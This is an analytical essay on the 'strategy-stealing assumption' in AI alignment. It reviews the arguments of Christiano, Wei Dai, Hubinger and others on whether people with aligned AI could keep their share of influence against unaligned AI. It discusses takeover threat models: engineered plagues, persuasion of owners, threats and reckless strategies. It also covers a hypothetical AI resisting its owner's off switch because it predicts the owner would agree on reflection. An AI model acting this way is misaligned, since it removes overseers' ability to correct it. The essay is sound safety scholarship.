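Finally, the policy must still make sense when someone else follows it. Taylor considers this a major problem. The best way to gain resources depends on who and where one is, and a plan to buy the farm next door is useless to someone who lives in a city. An "action" in her game therefore has to stand for a general method of turning one's circumstances into a plan. She says it isn't obvious how anyone could work out that method by watching another agent.

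In an earlier attempt at the colour game, five people each picked a partner, and anyone who wasn't in a mutual pair had to pay everyone else. Two players who picked each other would always beat the other three. However, the game isn't symmetric by Taylor's definition, because "pick player 2" refers to a particular person, and a third player can't get the same result by also picking player 2. Many real strategies are like this. If an unaligned AI signs an exclusive contract with the only supplier of some component, its rivals can copy the contract and still have no components.

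### Christiano's argument

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) named the premise that would let Taylor's result apply to the real world. He starts with a world where people control 99% of resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. If people could form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, they should on average end up with 99% of the influence over the future. His reasons for thinking they could do this amount to three premises.

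One idea is that the long-run outcome depends mainly on which preferences have influence, and how much. People alive today can do little about what the universe contains, but they can change who decides how to use it.

Most influence is also flexible, meaning that its holder can decide later what to use it for. Money, land and computing power are examples. This matters because people don't yet know what they want in the very long run and need time to think, whereas an AI that wants paperclips can plan for them from the start. If the best plans for making paperclips begin with the same purchases as the best plans for keeping one's options open, people lose nothing by waiting to decide what they want.

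The last premise is that an aligned AI can gather flexible influence as well as an unaligned one can. It could make the same investments and put the profits into its owner's account. One reader objected that an unaligned AI is pursuing a final goal, not influence, so an aligned AI without such a goal can't simply run the same planning procedure. Christiano answered that he is assuming that a good plan for long-term impact can be translated into a plan for gaining flexible influence.

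If all this is right, alignment researchers only need to build an AI that is "compatible with strategy-stealing", meaning that people who use it can gain and keep flexible influence about as well as an unaligned AI could. The AI doesn't have to understand human values or be trusted to design a good future, because people can work out what a good future is in their own time. The optimistic case described earlier therefore relies heavily on the strategy-stealing assumption, which replaces a very hard question about values with the question of whether people can keep their share of influence.

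Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and his post lists 11 ways it could fail. Some involve human vulnerabilities, such as the need to stay alive or the ease with which an AI might manipulate people, and others involve contests that reward threats or recklessness. He still thinks the assumption is a good approximation and that looking for exceptions is a useful way to find problems.

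### What the assumption is for

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, argued in the comments on the post that the strategy-stealing assumption is really a goal, because it suggests working to make strategy-stealing possible. He thought this was a good idea only if it isn't too hard and if flexible influence would give people most of what they want. Otherwise, he argued, it might be better to persuade the world's governments to prevent unaligned AI, or to seek a lead large enough to prevent it without governments' help. Christiano replied that he had meant the assumption as a premise for arguments of the form "if strategy-stealing works, this AI will lead to an acceptable outcome", but agreed that the research goal could use a better name.

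Wei Dai then pointed out that such an argument needs more than the stated assumption. Keeping 99% of the influence leads to an acceptable outcome only if people use it acceptably, and they could waste it or hand it to an AI that they wrongly trust. Christiano shares this worry. The term "strategy-stealing assumption" can therefore mean either that people can keep their share of influence, or that they can keep it and things will go well if they do.

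Wei Dai's more serious objection is that corrigibility and competitiveness may conflict. A corrigible AI respects its owner's wishes, even when they are mistaken. If the owner doesn't understand a subtle strategy and therefore won't approve it, the AI can't steal it. An unaligned AI has no owner to restrain it, and it can also exploit other people's mistakes.

Christiano's answer depends on how broadly the AI interprets its instructions. He has in mind an instruction such as "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", rather than "Start a car company". The AI could then use all its ability to find the best investment. Wei Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow wishes when arguing that the AI would be safe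 and on broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive.

According to Christiano, the narrow examples described one step in training, and he never meant the AI produced by that step to be more capable than its overseers. People would deploy an AI that had learned from a smarter one, so its judgement of which resources are worth having would reflect everything an unaligned AI knows. It would also serve the preferences its owner would have on reflection, which may differ from what the owner says.

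This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes the lowered goal much more demanding than it sounds. Christiano notes that an owner may be unable to tell whether they are in control of a situation. The AI would have to know what "remain in control" means for someone who can't check, and act on that correctly while competing at full speed. It would need to understand this part of human values very well, though it wouldn't need a complete theory of them.

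### One AI serving many values

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, has tried twice to define "compatible with strategy-stealing" precisely. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (Hubinger, 2019) starts from the problem that an AI may need some strategies to stay competitive that it can't easily justify to a human overseer. If the AI could show that a strategy doesn't favour any set of values over another, the overseer could approve the strategy without following every detail.

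He calls a method of pursuing goals value-neutral if it is equally useful for all the goals in some set. Suppose people with different goals each hold some resources, and each of them gets an AI that uses the same method. If the method is neutral, the division of resources between the goals should stay the same. Hubinger measures departures from this by the spread of the benefits:

neutrality = stdev { *V*ᵤ(*f*(*u*)) − *V*ᵤ(*π*₀) : *u* ∈ *Y* }

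Here *Y* is the set of goals, *f*(*u*) is what the AI does when it has goal *u*, *π*₀ is doing nothing, and *V*ᵤ measures how well something serves goal *u* on a scale comparable across goals. A result of zero means perfect neutrality.

Suppose an AI can pursue profit, scientific knowledge or clean air. If it improves each by 10 units, the standard deviation of the improvements is 0. If it improves them by 18, 10 and 2 units, the average is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 6.5. In the second case, someone who cares about all three would be better off than with no AI, but the world would shift towards profit. Hubinger adapted the formula from an existing measure of an AI's side effects, which averages the sizes of such changes and so can't distinguish these two cases.

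One difficulty with the formula is that some goals are harder than others for any agent. A commenter gave the example of an AI that could make many paperclips but no perpetual-motion machines. Under the formula, this AI would count as biased towards paperclips, even though the difference is due to the laws of physics.

Hubinger's second attempt, *Operationalizing Compatibility With Strategy-Stealing* (2020), compares how much effort the AI effectively puts into each goal. It ranks all possible actions from best to worst for a goal, then finds the fraction *q*\* for which a random pick from the top *q*\* of actions does as well, on average, as the AI. The AI's optimisation power for that goal is −log₂ *q*\* bits. An AI that matches a random pick from the best 1/1,024 of actions has 10 bits, and one that matches a random pick from the best eighth has 3.

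A way of building AI is compatible with strategy-stealing if its optimisation power varies little from goal to goal. It can be compatible even if it produces far fewer cures for cancer than paperclips, as long as its actions rank equally high for both goals. Impossible goals remain a problem, because all actions tie when none achieves anything. Hubinger excludes these goals by requiring that choosing actions more selectively always gives a better result.

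His main example is an AI that tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, tells it. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he presumably also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. Suppose the AI is much better at making money than at serving his other aims, because current training methods work best on things that are easy to measure, such as profit. Pichai might give it a lot of power to make money without realising that his other aims will suffer. Or he might realise it and do so anyway, because Google has to compete with companies that use similar systems.

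This AI is intent-aligned and might be as good at making money as any unaligned rival, but the future still moves away from what its owner wants. Hubinger therefore treats compatibility with strategy-stealing as a requirement largely separate from intent alignment, at least on a simple understanding of intent alignment. One commenter on the earlier post asked why people couldn't tell an AI not to push too hard on the values it understands until it has worked out the others. Pichai could give that instruction if he noticed the problem, but waiting would put Google at a disadvantage if its competitors didn't wait too.

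After Wei Dai pointed out the confusion, Hubinger also realized he had been using "strategy-stealing" in two senses. One concerns whether an AI can copy other agents' strategies, as in Christiano's argument. The other concerns whether a single kind of AI, copied many times and given to people with different values, would help some values more than others. Hubinger expects the two to coincide in practice, because he thinks developers will mostly copy one successful design rather than invent new ones. If everyone has the same AI, an agent can fall behind only if the AI serves that agent's goals less well.

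That reasoning covers differences between AIs, but not differences between their owners. In the freight brokers' price war, the cautious owners would have given up their routes even if both firms had used the same perfectly neutral system. Hubinger's measure would detect an AI that is bad at pursuing cautious goals, but not the disadvantage that caution itself creates in some contests.

### Whether the framework applies at all

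A more general objection is that these contests differ so much from Taylor's game that the comparison is misleading. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), an essay written under Hubinger's mentorship, argues that the concept from game theory almost never applies directly to the situations where people invoke it. It also argues that Taylor's results are too weak to support Christiano's model, because one covers a very particular kind of game and the other requires a coalition of a certain size that already knows its rivals' strategies.

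The essay also questions the assumptions behind asking how a majority of aligned AIs would fare: that aligned AIs exist, that people can work with them effectively, and that power is spread among several groups. If a single system takes control early, there is nobody left to copy. Even if power stays divided, a far more intelligent AI may have options that people can't use or imagine, and some values may be easier to pursue than others.

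The essay's most important objection is that people might not be able to copy an unaligned AI's strategy. Knowing that an equally good strategy exists doesn't help people find it, just as the board-game proof doesn't show the first player which moves to make. An unaligned AI would have good reason to disguise its strategy, and people might not understand it even if they could see it. Copying such an AI reliably would require solving most of what researchers normally mean by the alignment problem, so the essay concludes that the assumption doesn't divide the problem into easier parts.

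This complaint conflates two different proofs. Taylor's theorem does give the majority a strategy, which is to split into groups the same size as the rival group and have each follow the rivals' policy. But the theorem assumes that the majority knows this policy, and a deceptive rival would hide it, so the complaint still holds. Christiano could reply that people don't need to copy any particular AI if their own AIs can find equally good strategies. That would answer the complaint, but only if aligned AI is as capable as unaligned AI, which is the other condition in the optimistic case.

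The essay partly accepts the idea, because success in many contests depends largely on one general-purpose resource. Players of the strategy game StarCraft, for example, expect the side with the higher income to win in the long run, even though the two sides have different units and abilities. If computing power or money plays this role in the real contest, aligned AIs may not have to copy anything, because what to acquire will be obvious.

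A commenter on the essay thought that Christiano had described the problems with the strategy-stealing assumption very well but had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. In the commenter's view, the assumption is more or less totally false and not worth anyone's time. If people can do everything that unaligned AIs can, and each side starts with half of all resources, people should end up with half of the future. The same should hold for any other starting division. But an unaligned AI could start wars and pandemics that hurt people much more than they hurt the AI. People also quarrel among themselves, obey laws and customs, and aren't sure what they want.

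Defenders reply that people who use the strategy-stealing assumption seldom take it as given, and instead ask why it might fail in a particular case and how much that would matter. Christiano and the commenter largely agree about what the failures are, so they mostly disagree about how much they matter.

Taylor's theorem can't settle that disagreement because it doesn't cover contests that are only nearly symmetric. Suppose the 99 players copy their rival but perform 5% worse. If shares are proportional to performance, they still get 98.9% of the total and the assumption is an excellent approximation, but they get nothing if the best performer takes everything.

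## Disadvantages that come from human needs, minds and institutions

People can match a rival's strategy only if they are able and willing to do what it does, and they have needs, habits and loyalties that an AI may lack. Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. The first, which he thinks matters most, is that people may have no aligned AI to help them compete. Some of the others, such as threats and recklessness, come from the competition itself. Six come from people and the institutions they work through, so they would remain even if everyone had a capable and aligned AI.

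### Heirs and institutions

People die and their successors want other things, so a 16th-century noble with very specific hopes for the distant future had almost no way to act on them. Christiano points out that a noble who expected later generations to be wiser could simply wait and make sure that civilisation did nothing rash. One with cruder aims could try to nudge the culture, or encourage people of similar temperament to have more children. An AI whose goals stay fixed for centuries doesn't face the problem of values changing between generations, so it can rely on plans that human heirs might abandon.

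Christiano calls value drift between generations the most obvious and important way strategy-stealing has failed in the past, but he is perhaps ten times less worried about it than about other kinds of drift. Every generation took over from one with different values, so he is inclined to give the next one the same chance. He might easily have been born into it, and if he thinks he sees further than his ancestors did, he should expect his descendants to see further still. He also wrote in 2019 that there was a good chance that machines would be making most decisions within 60 years, after which handing over to a new generation would be optional.

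This reasoning works best if later generations form their values roughly as earlier ones did. Christiano says he would be less happy to defer to people changed by genetic engineering, or to people whose values came from a strange interaction of technology and culture. He finds it much less clear when he should extend the same sympathy to AI. If AI systems write and circulate most of the culture, as Kulveit and colleagues think possible, children will learn their values partly from a source that no earlier generation had. The resulting drift in values would look more like the kinds that worry Christiano.

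Institutions also pursue aims that none of their members chose. If some aims make it easier to build an effective institution, those aims gain an advantage that people with other aims can't copy. Christiano's example is a society that comes to pursue broad versions of short-term metrics because large groups work much better that way. He thinks a narrow obsession with short-term metrics might correct itself over the very long run. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which doubts much of the wider argument, allows that something similar may be plausible if AI systems are partly misaligned but don't seek power.

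An institution's rules can have the same effect. In a parliament with obscure procedures, a manoeuvre may help members with one set of values and be useless to everyone else. The others can't copy it, so they need to keep the option of setting up a different parliament. Christiano is unsure whether even that would be enough.

He considers institutions a real problem but a smaller one than AI alignment. He thinks they are considerably weaker than individual people and will probably remain so over the medium term, and that the principles that help align AI may also help align institutions. But he would worry more about institutions if AI alignment weren't an issue. The optimistic case assumes it isn't, so his low ranking of institutions gives that case little support.

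Others doubt that institutions are weak. The essay *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* starts from a world in which, using illustrative numbers, people have 60% of the agency and states and corporations have 20% each. It then supposes that every person has an AI aligned with them, and concludes that this would help at the margin but not solve the problem. States and corporations can use AI too, so personal representatives might only help people keep up with them.

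When Greenblatt argued that shareholders and politicians would use aligned AI to protect their own power, a defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* raised a similar objection. The defender said that chief executives and prime ministers often serve the organisations they are supposed to direct in exchange for status, money and some power, mostly without noticing that they have made this bargain. Greenblatt thought that people in charge would be too shrewd to build an AI that followed the organisation's mission instead of their own wishes. If a few organisations did drift out of human control, he expected everyone else to restrain them through the courts, or at worst to lose part of the world's resources to them.

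Another co-author described a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI. Some officials want its written principles to favour world peace and others want them to favour domestic interests, so it gets a confused mix of both. Factions keep trying to rewrite the principles, and the AI ends up helping one power structure grow while everyone else permanently loses influence. Greenblatt agreed that infighting could cause a catastrophe if it produced an AI whose target was seriously misaligned with humanity as a whole. His optimism therefore applies to AI that answers to particular people, whereas a government department's AI may answer to a document that nobody fully supports.

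### Bodies and minds as targets

An aligned AI usually has to keep its owner alive, because people want to live and need time to work out what they want before they can tell their AI. An AI that cares only about paperclips has nobody to protect, so it can gain an advantage from an engineered plague or from damage to the ecosystems that people rely on. Christiano notes that the asymmetry may also favor humans, because machines depend on a lot of complicated infrastructure.

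Christiano says the problem arises because an aligned AI's goal refers to a person. "Do what this human wants" is a simple goal only while the human is there to consult. Without them, the goal would require a full description of what they value, which nobody knows how to write. He thinks people could, as a last resort, go into some kind of storage until it was safe to revive them. Most would be very unhappy with a world that required this, and he is almost certain this won't be necessary.

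One commenter objected that a good strategy is useless to someone who has already been killed. If two gunmen are equally fast and one plans to shoot first, the other can't save himself by noticing the plan and copying it. The commenter thought current technology favours attackers so strongly that a hostile group with 0.25% of the world's resources would probably win, especially if it stayed hidden until it struck. Another reader replied that the strategy-stealing assumption requires only that people have an equally good strategy, which they can use without first seeing their rival's. That is correct, but people who don't know they have an enemy have little reason to use such a strategy in time.

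Greenblatt's version of the argument assumes that people have already made themselves robust to weapons such as engineered diseases, which he expects to take a year or two once AI is vastly superhuman. He grants that there might be huge problems during that time. Until then, human fragility could still make the strategy-stealing assumption fail outright, since a plague can kill people even if they own a large majority of the world's wealth.

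Rivals can also exploit an AI's dependence on a person through persuasion. If an AI's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, a rival can redirect the AI by changing what Paul wants. Paul could protect himself by talking to other people only under tightly controlled conditions. Christiano suspects that persuasion might be a worse problem than physical fragility, because people would find it much harder to give up contact with one another than to avoid physical dangers.

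Persuasion can also favour some values over others, even when only humans do the persuading. It might be easier to convert people to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle set of values. Believers could then spread it by argument, and their opponents would have no equally effective response. Christiano, who credits Wei Dai with this point, thinks it matters more in the end than fragility because it applies before very powerful AI exists.

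He has mixed feelings about whether all of this is bad. He approves of some kinds of argument, and he accepts that his own views partly come from kinds he wouldn't approve of. But if a computer searched through every possible argument until it found one that convinced somebody to maximise complexity, he wouldn't conclude that maximising complexity was probably fine.

A critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that new persuasion tools should help all sides about equally if people still own the media companies and AI doesn't lie outrageously, because anyone could then promote their views by accepting slightly lower quality. The critic also expects people to notice manipulation if it became obviously bad. Others replied that relentless optimisation can do great harm without outright lies, and that people may become less able to recognise manipulation as it gradually changes their tastes. Neither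 side offered evidence about systems far more persuasive than humans. Even equally good tools wouldn't remove advantages that come from the message itself, such as a simple ideology being easier to spread than a subtle one.

### What people want besides influence

In a comment sorting Christiano's points, Lukas Finnveden attributed several of them to people caring about more than long-term influence. People could avoid most plagues and most manipulation by living in sealed rooms and speaking to nobody, but they want contact with the world. An AI with a single long-run goal could take whatever precautions work without giving up anything it values.

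Christiano illustrates the general problem with savings. People hold 99% of all resources and devote a tenth of them to influencing the future, while an unaligned AI holds 1% and devotes all of it. For every 100 units of resources in the world, people therefore invest 9.9 and the AI invests 1. If influence is proportional to investment, the AI ends up with 1/10.9, or about 9%. In general, an AI that starts with a share *u* and saves everything ends up with

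*u* / (*u* + *s*(1 − *u*))

where *s* is the fraction that people devote to the future.

| Fraction that people devote to the future | AI's share of influence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|
| All of it | 1.0% |
| Half | 2.0% |
| A tenth | 9.2% |
| A hundredth | 50.3% |

Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage for the AI that leaves the rest of the strategy-stealing argument intact, although the AI's share would keep growing if people went on investing less than it did. He suggests considering only people's preferences about the long run, and giving less weight to people who care about it less. A majority might also recover some of the loss by taxing savers. For example, if a tax took half of what the AI saved and the government invested the money on people's behalf, the AI's share would fall from 9.2% to 4.6%.

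Wei Dai called this answer "too glib". After enough thought, people might wish they had cared far more about the distant future. A single loss could then deprive them of much of what they would have valued most. He also questioned whether people would lose only once if their values are inconsistent over time. For example, someone who always means to start saving next year repeats the same mistake every year.

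People can also lose influence because of their scruples. An agent that cares only about the long run may expand by ruthless methods that people would refuse to use because of the harm they cause along the way. Wei Dai's extreme example is a world in which the best way to gain resources involves running huge numbers of computer programs that suffer. Anyone who cared about that suffering would have to grow more slowly or do something they thought monstrous. He added that an unaligned AI might choose such a method to stop people from copying it, though Christiano wasn't sure this was possible.

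Christiano expects people's short-term preferences to be mostly compatible with defending themselves and acquiring resources, but he says he isn't confident. His view is easier to accept for preferences about spending than for moral objections. Most people can save more if they see a reason to, and a government can make them. But refusing to cause suffering is one of the things people want influence for, so giving that up to gain influence would sacrifice part of what they wanted.

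### Deferring to a mistaken owner

An owner who wants the right things may still have bad ideas about how to get them. This is why Wei Dai thinks that corrigibility conflicts with competitiveness. He later gave the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player can see that the opponent is getting into better positions, and may know that good positions win games, but that isn't enough to know where to move. An AI assistant that followed the player's own ideas about how to win would lose. To have a chance, the player would have to let the assistant make every decision, with winning as its only aim.

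An AI that served its owner's preferences on reflection, as Christiano proposes, would take the better positions anyway. He also argues that an owner who understood this debate would expect the AI to gather whatever resources its rivals found most useful. He thinks the AI should then do at least as well as it would by stealing their strategy.

Several readers were unsure what kind of preference Christiano meant, because he had also called these preferences "short-term". Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, worried that such an AI would give people sweets and junk food, because people like the taste on reflection and refuse mainly because of the later effects. Christiano answered that he meant preferences about the near future, and that people rank near-term outcomes partly by their later consequences. He usually had in mind short-term preferences for control, knowledge and resources.

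Wei Dai also distinguished between understanding an AI's plan and evaluating it. An owner understands a plan by grasping the reasons for it, perhaps after another AI has explained them. To evaluate a plan, the owner only needs to follow a procedure that scores it, and other AIs can do parts of this. Since people may be unable to understand a superhuman strategy, Wei Dai guessed that Christiano's competitive AI would have to carry out plans that its owner could evaluate but not understand.

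This makes the AI more competitive, but Wei Dai objected that it might no longer be corrigible in the original sense. He quoted a definition from a paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research group. Under that definition, a corrigible AI accepts correction and shutdown, doesn't deceive or manipulate its creators, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also preserves its creators' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Wei Dai understood the point to be that someone could always stop the AI by pressing a physical off switch. An AI that serves reflective preferences might decide, rightly or wrongly, that its owner would really want it to keep running. It would then resist the person trying to press the switch.

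Suppose the careful freight broker's AI signs a lease on a large warehouse. The owner can't see the point and orders the AI to cancel. A corrigible AI, as MIRI defines it, cancels the lease even if the warehouse would have won the firm the whole market. An AI that serves the preferences the owner would have on reflection might keep the lease because it predicts the owner would come to agree.

Christiano answered that he hadn't meant to equate corrigibility with serving reflective preferences. He expects people to want, on reflection, an AI that they can correct, so an AI that serves them well should usually accept correction. If it didn't, it must either have found something its owner would prefer or have made a predictable mistake, which an AI smart enough to follow this debate might avoid. He also said that developers may want to always enforce corrigibility, even when the owner's reflective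 preferences are against it, to guard against errors.

Wei Dai replied that the AI would still need to know how its owner would want to reflect, and start from an accurate picture of the right person. It could correctly learn that the owner wants an off switch today and still wrongly conclude that they would change their mind. Christiano agreed that the AI must be trying to do the right thing, and that a failure here is the main way his approach is likely to go wrong. A participant in a later discussion was more pessimistic, and thought that because people's values conflict with one another, extended reflection could lead almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad. But this participant conceded that current AI systems already extrapolate people's values to some extent, sometimes with surprisingly sane results.

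Even owners who ask only for results and leave the methods to the AI can use an enforced off switch to stop a good plan, which puts them at a competitive disadvantage. The disadvantage would be small if owners rarely stepped in, but they are most likely to do so when a plan looks strange, and plans that no human would think of will often look strange.

### Advice that nobody takes

An aligned AI can't help someone who ignores its advice. Greenblatt's optimism depends on people asking their AI whether a new arrangement would reduce their power, and taking the answer seriously. In the 2025 discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave arguments for and against expecting people to do this, and said that he hadn't made up his mind. His case for pessimism included a proposed "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", according to which an AI that satisfies people's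 preferences won't create wisdom if they lack it.

Byrnes gives the example of Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, who could have asked the world's best economists about price controls. Byrnes says that all of them would have advised against the controls, but Chávez either didn't ask or didn't listen, and it is hard to see why he would have treated an AI differently. Religious fundamentalists would avoid an AI with a reputation for converting people away from their faith. Other people might watch AIs debate a belief they were attached to and come away with better excuses for holding it.

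Byrnes gives another example from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when, as he describes it, American officials outlawed testing people for the disease. People could see that this was a bad idea without help from an AI. Byrnes suggests that junior officials asked what the standard procedure was, while senior officials asked how to avoid embarrassment. An AI aligned with these officials could have answered both questions well, and testing could still have remained illegal.

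Optimists can reply that if people end up miserable or dead when they had the chance to change course, their AI can't have been aligned with them. Byrnes thinks this is mistaken because people want incompatible things. Someone may want to survive and also want never to question a cherished belief, and an AI can put the second wish ahead of the first. Developers could build an AI that prioritizes the wishes people would endorse on reflection, but then the wisdom would come from the developers, and customers could choose a more flattering product. The AI would also be changing its users by design, so it would be hard to say they were still in control. Wei Dai's worry about the off switch leads to the same difficulty.

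Another commenter extended Christiano's savings argument to people who ignore AI advice. Those people would lose influence, but others would listen and keep theirs, so humanity would suffer a one-time loss without being completely disempowered. The commenter accepted that human control over the future might fall a hundredfold if only 1% of people listened properly, but hoped that these people could help the rest get better at listening.

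A hundredfold loss is very serious in the world that Christiano describes. If the 1% of people who listen to good advice have average wealth, they hold 0.99% of all resources and the unaligned AI holds 1%. If everyone else eventually loses everything, the AI gets slightly more than half of the influence over the future. If 90% listen, the AI gets only 1.1%. The reply is therefore convincing if the owners of most of the world's wealth take good advice, but much weaker if only a small minority does.

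Byrnes answered that some problems require almost everyone to act wisely. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty to stop a race to the bottom on AI oversight, but the other half think this is stupid and refuse to join, the race continues and affects both halves. An official who ignores a pandemic warning can likewise cause other people's deaths, whereas someone who ignores good financial advice mostly loses their own money.

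## Disadvantages that come from the contest itself: threats, recklessness and waste

If everyone had a perfectly aligned AI, listened to its advice and cared only about the distant future, most of the failures on Christiano's list would disappear. Four would remain, because they depend on what each side can threaten, risk or agree to. Three of these are threats, recklessness and the ease with which some agents can join forces. Christiano gives little weight to the fourth, which is that people may have some of their influence through simulations of civilisations like ours. This could make the best strategies very strange, but it doesn't obviously break the strategy-stealing assumption.

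### Threats by a small minority

Christiano doubts that powerful agents deciding together what to do with the universe will simply divide it up and each do as they like with their share. They may trade, care about what happens in other agents' shares, or be able to destroy things that others value. The outcome then depends on bargaining, and an agent's values can strengthen or weaken its position regardless of its resources.

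In his example, 99% of the agents have one set of values and 1% have another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this strategy, because nobody would believe that it would risk its own 99% to gain the last 1%.

If the majority gives in, it keeps 50%. If it refuses, it keeps 99% when the minority is bluffing and nothing when it isn't. The majority therefore does better by giving in if it thinks the chance that the threat is real is above 49.5%. A smaller demand needs much less credibility. If the minority asks for only a tenth of the world, the majority should give in once it puts that chance above one in eleven.

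The majority could announce that it never gives in to threats, and a minority that believed this would have nothing to gain from making one. But the majority has to seem willing to lose everything if the minority carries out its threat anyway. That may be especially hard for people whose AIs accept correction, because everyone knows that the owners could panic and overrule the AIs at the last minute. Christiano has no strong view on how serious the problem is, though he can imagine it being a big deal. He notes that such threats could also occur in the near future.

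### Winning by being willing to lose everything

Some agents don't mind if the world is destroyed, so they can use productive but dangerous methods that others won't copy. Wei Dai devised a small game to show how this can help a reckless player. The game has two players, A and B, who value the outcomes differently, and at most one of them can win.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
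| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A would much rather lose to B than see both of them ruined, while B doesn't care which way it loses.

Player A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both players lose. Surrendering gives B the win. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and pressing gives B the 60% chance of winning. If B also passes, each player has a 50% chance of winning. A can choose a move by first working out what B would do.

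1. Passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to B, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and surrendering is worth nothing. B will press.
2. If A passes, A therefore expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.
3. If A presses, A expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
4. If A surrenders, A gets 2, so A surrenders.

B wins without pressing the button or threatening to. A has an identical button with the same odds, but can't use it to the same effect because A would lose more from ruin. The freight owners who gave up their routes in the price war were in much the same position as A.

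The table below shows how much of this depends on B's indifference by varying the players' values. A player who fears ruin values the rival's win at 2, and a player who doesn't fear ruin values it at 0.

| A fears ruin | B fears ruin | What happens | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A surrenders | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | Both pass, and each has an even chance | 0% |
| No | Yes | A presses | 40% |
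| No | No | A presses | 40% |

Two cautious players get the best result, worth 2.5 to each. But a reckless player facing a cautious one has a 60% chance of winning if it moves first and a 100% chance if it moves second, compared with 50% for a second cautious player.

A surrenders only because it values B's win at more than 1.8. Two AI companies with similar aims might value each other's wins that highly. People competing with an AI that wanted only paperclips probably wouldn't, because its victory would be about as bad for them as ruin. They would press the button and accept a 40% chance of catastrophe. The game is therefore a better model of careful people losing to careless people than of people losing to an AI with alien goals.

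Christiano doesn't think recklessness is a big problem overall. He argues that extinction is much easier to cause deliberately than by accident, and that the few people trying to cause it are not rare enough to make accidents the larger danger. He adds that this depends on technology and could change. Wei Dai pointed out that some people do want everyone dead, for instance to end suffering, and could build AIs that share this aim. Christiano agreed that they would have an advantage and might deserve a separate place on the list.

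His argument is about which actors are likely to cause a disaster. In Dai's game, the reckless player gets everything without a disaster happening, so recklessness could affect who holds power even if accidents are rare.

Lukas Finnveden noticed a less dramatic version of the problem, in which small groups leave safety to large ones. Suppose a precaution uses 0.1% of the world's resources and lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A coalition that owns 99% of everything gains 0.99% on average, so it should take the precaution. An AI that owns 1% gains only 0.01%, less than the precaution uses, so it should leave the precaution to the coalition. One such precaution barely changes anyone's share, but if new technologies keep creating dangers, the coalition repeatedly uses up its resources and the AI's share grows as a result.

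### Agents that combine more easily

Christiano thinks AIs are especially likely to have goals that are easy to write down and reason about. An AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples could agree on an exact exchange rate and then act as a single agent that wants both. People who want to keep their options open can't merge their aims this way, because they don't yet know what they will want. They have to set up a joint venture and then find a way to govern whatever it produces.

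If all the unaligned AIs combine and become more efficient as a result, people may be unable to form even one group that works equally well. This undermines the step in the strategy-stealing argument that divides the human majority into 99 groups, each as effective as the AIs. How much people lose depends on whether the AIs' gain is one-off or recurring. If merging doubles the AIs' resources once, their share rises from 1% to about 2%. If it lets them grow 1% a year faster than everyone else, their share reaches 2.7% after a century and 59% after five centuries.

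Christiano doesn't expect this to matter much, because he thinks people have reasonably good ways to cooperate while keeping their influence flexible. He also expects groups with diverse preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually, since otherwise they could agree on a change that benefits everyone. Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with raising the problem, replied that this amounts to saying coordination is easy in the long run. Dai thinks it could also be hard, especially across cosmic distances, and is uncertain enough to take both possibilities seriously.

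### Whether the long run is a fixed prize

Taylor's theorem has a unit-sum condition, which requires the players' values to add up to a fixed total. Dai designed the button game to break this condition: the values add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose. Dai finds it confusing that the strategy-stealing assumption is so popular among AI safety researchers when the world, and technological races in particular, is obviously not like Taylor's game.

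Greenblatt replied that if people had almost completely solved alignment, the situation would be mostly unit-sum for those who care about the long run. Such people mainly want lasting resources, and nearly all of these are in distant stars, whose number doesn't depend on who wins a contest on Earth. He accepted a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space collapses into a more stable state, destroying everything as the collapse spreads.

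Dai answered that wars could destroy or degrade much of what the players are competing for. Even if no war happens, the possibility of one lets some parties threaten mutual destruction, and more altruistic parties can't copy them. Greenblatt expected negotiation to be fairly easy. Dai pointed out that it is easy in the button game too. The result there is efficient, since nobody takes a risk and no other outcome would be better for both players, but the cautious player still loses.

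I think this is the point on which their disagreement turns.

Greenblatt's reply is a good reason to expect little waste, but a much weaker reason to expect a majority to keep its share. Successful negotiation preserves the total available to the parties, but it doesn't determine how they divide it.

Dai also questioned whether long-run value adds up across owners. Some speculative uses of black holes would make resources worth more when one owner holds more of them. If value rose with the square of resources, for example, two owners with half the resources each would get a quarter of the maximum value apiece. Staying separate would lose half of the possible total, which would give each owner an extra reason to fight for the whole.

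### Burning resources to win a race

Greenblatt and Dai also disagreed about whether a race into space would consume much of the prize. Dai illustrated his view with a contest between two players who each own half of one galaxy and want a second, empty one. Each burns some of what it owns to get there, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to their efforts. If A burns *a* and B burns *b*, A ends up with

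*U* = (0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

A keeps adding effort until one more unit would gain one unit of the second galaxy, which happens when *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. B is in the same position, so *a* and *b* both equal 0.25. Each player uses up half of its original property, wins half of the second galaxy and ends with 0.75. If both had made the same tiny effort, they would still have divided the second galaxy equally and ended with almost 1 each.

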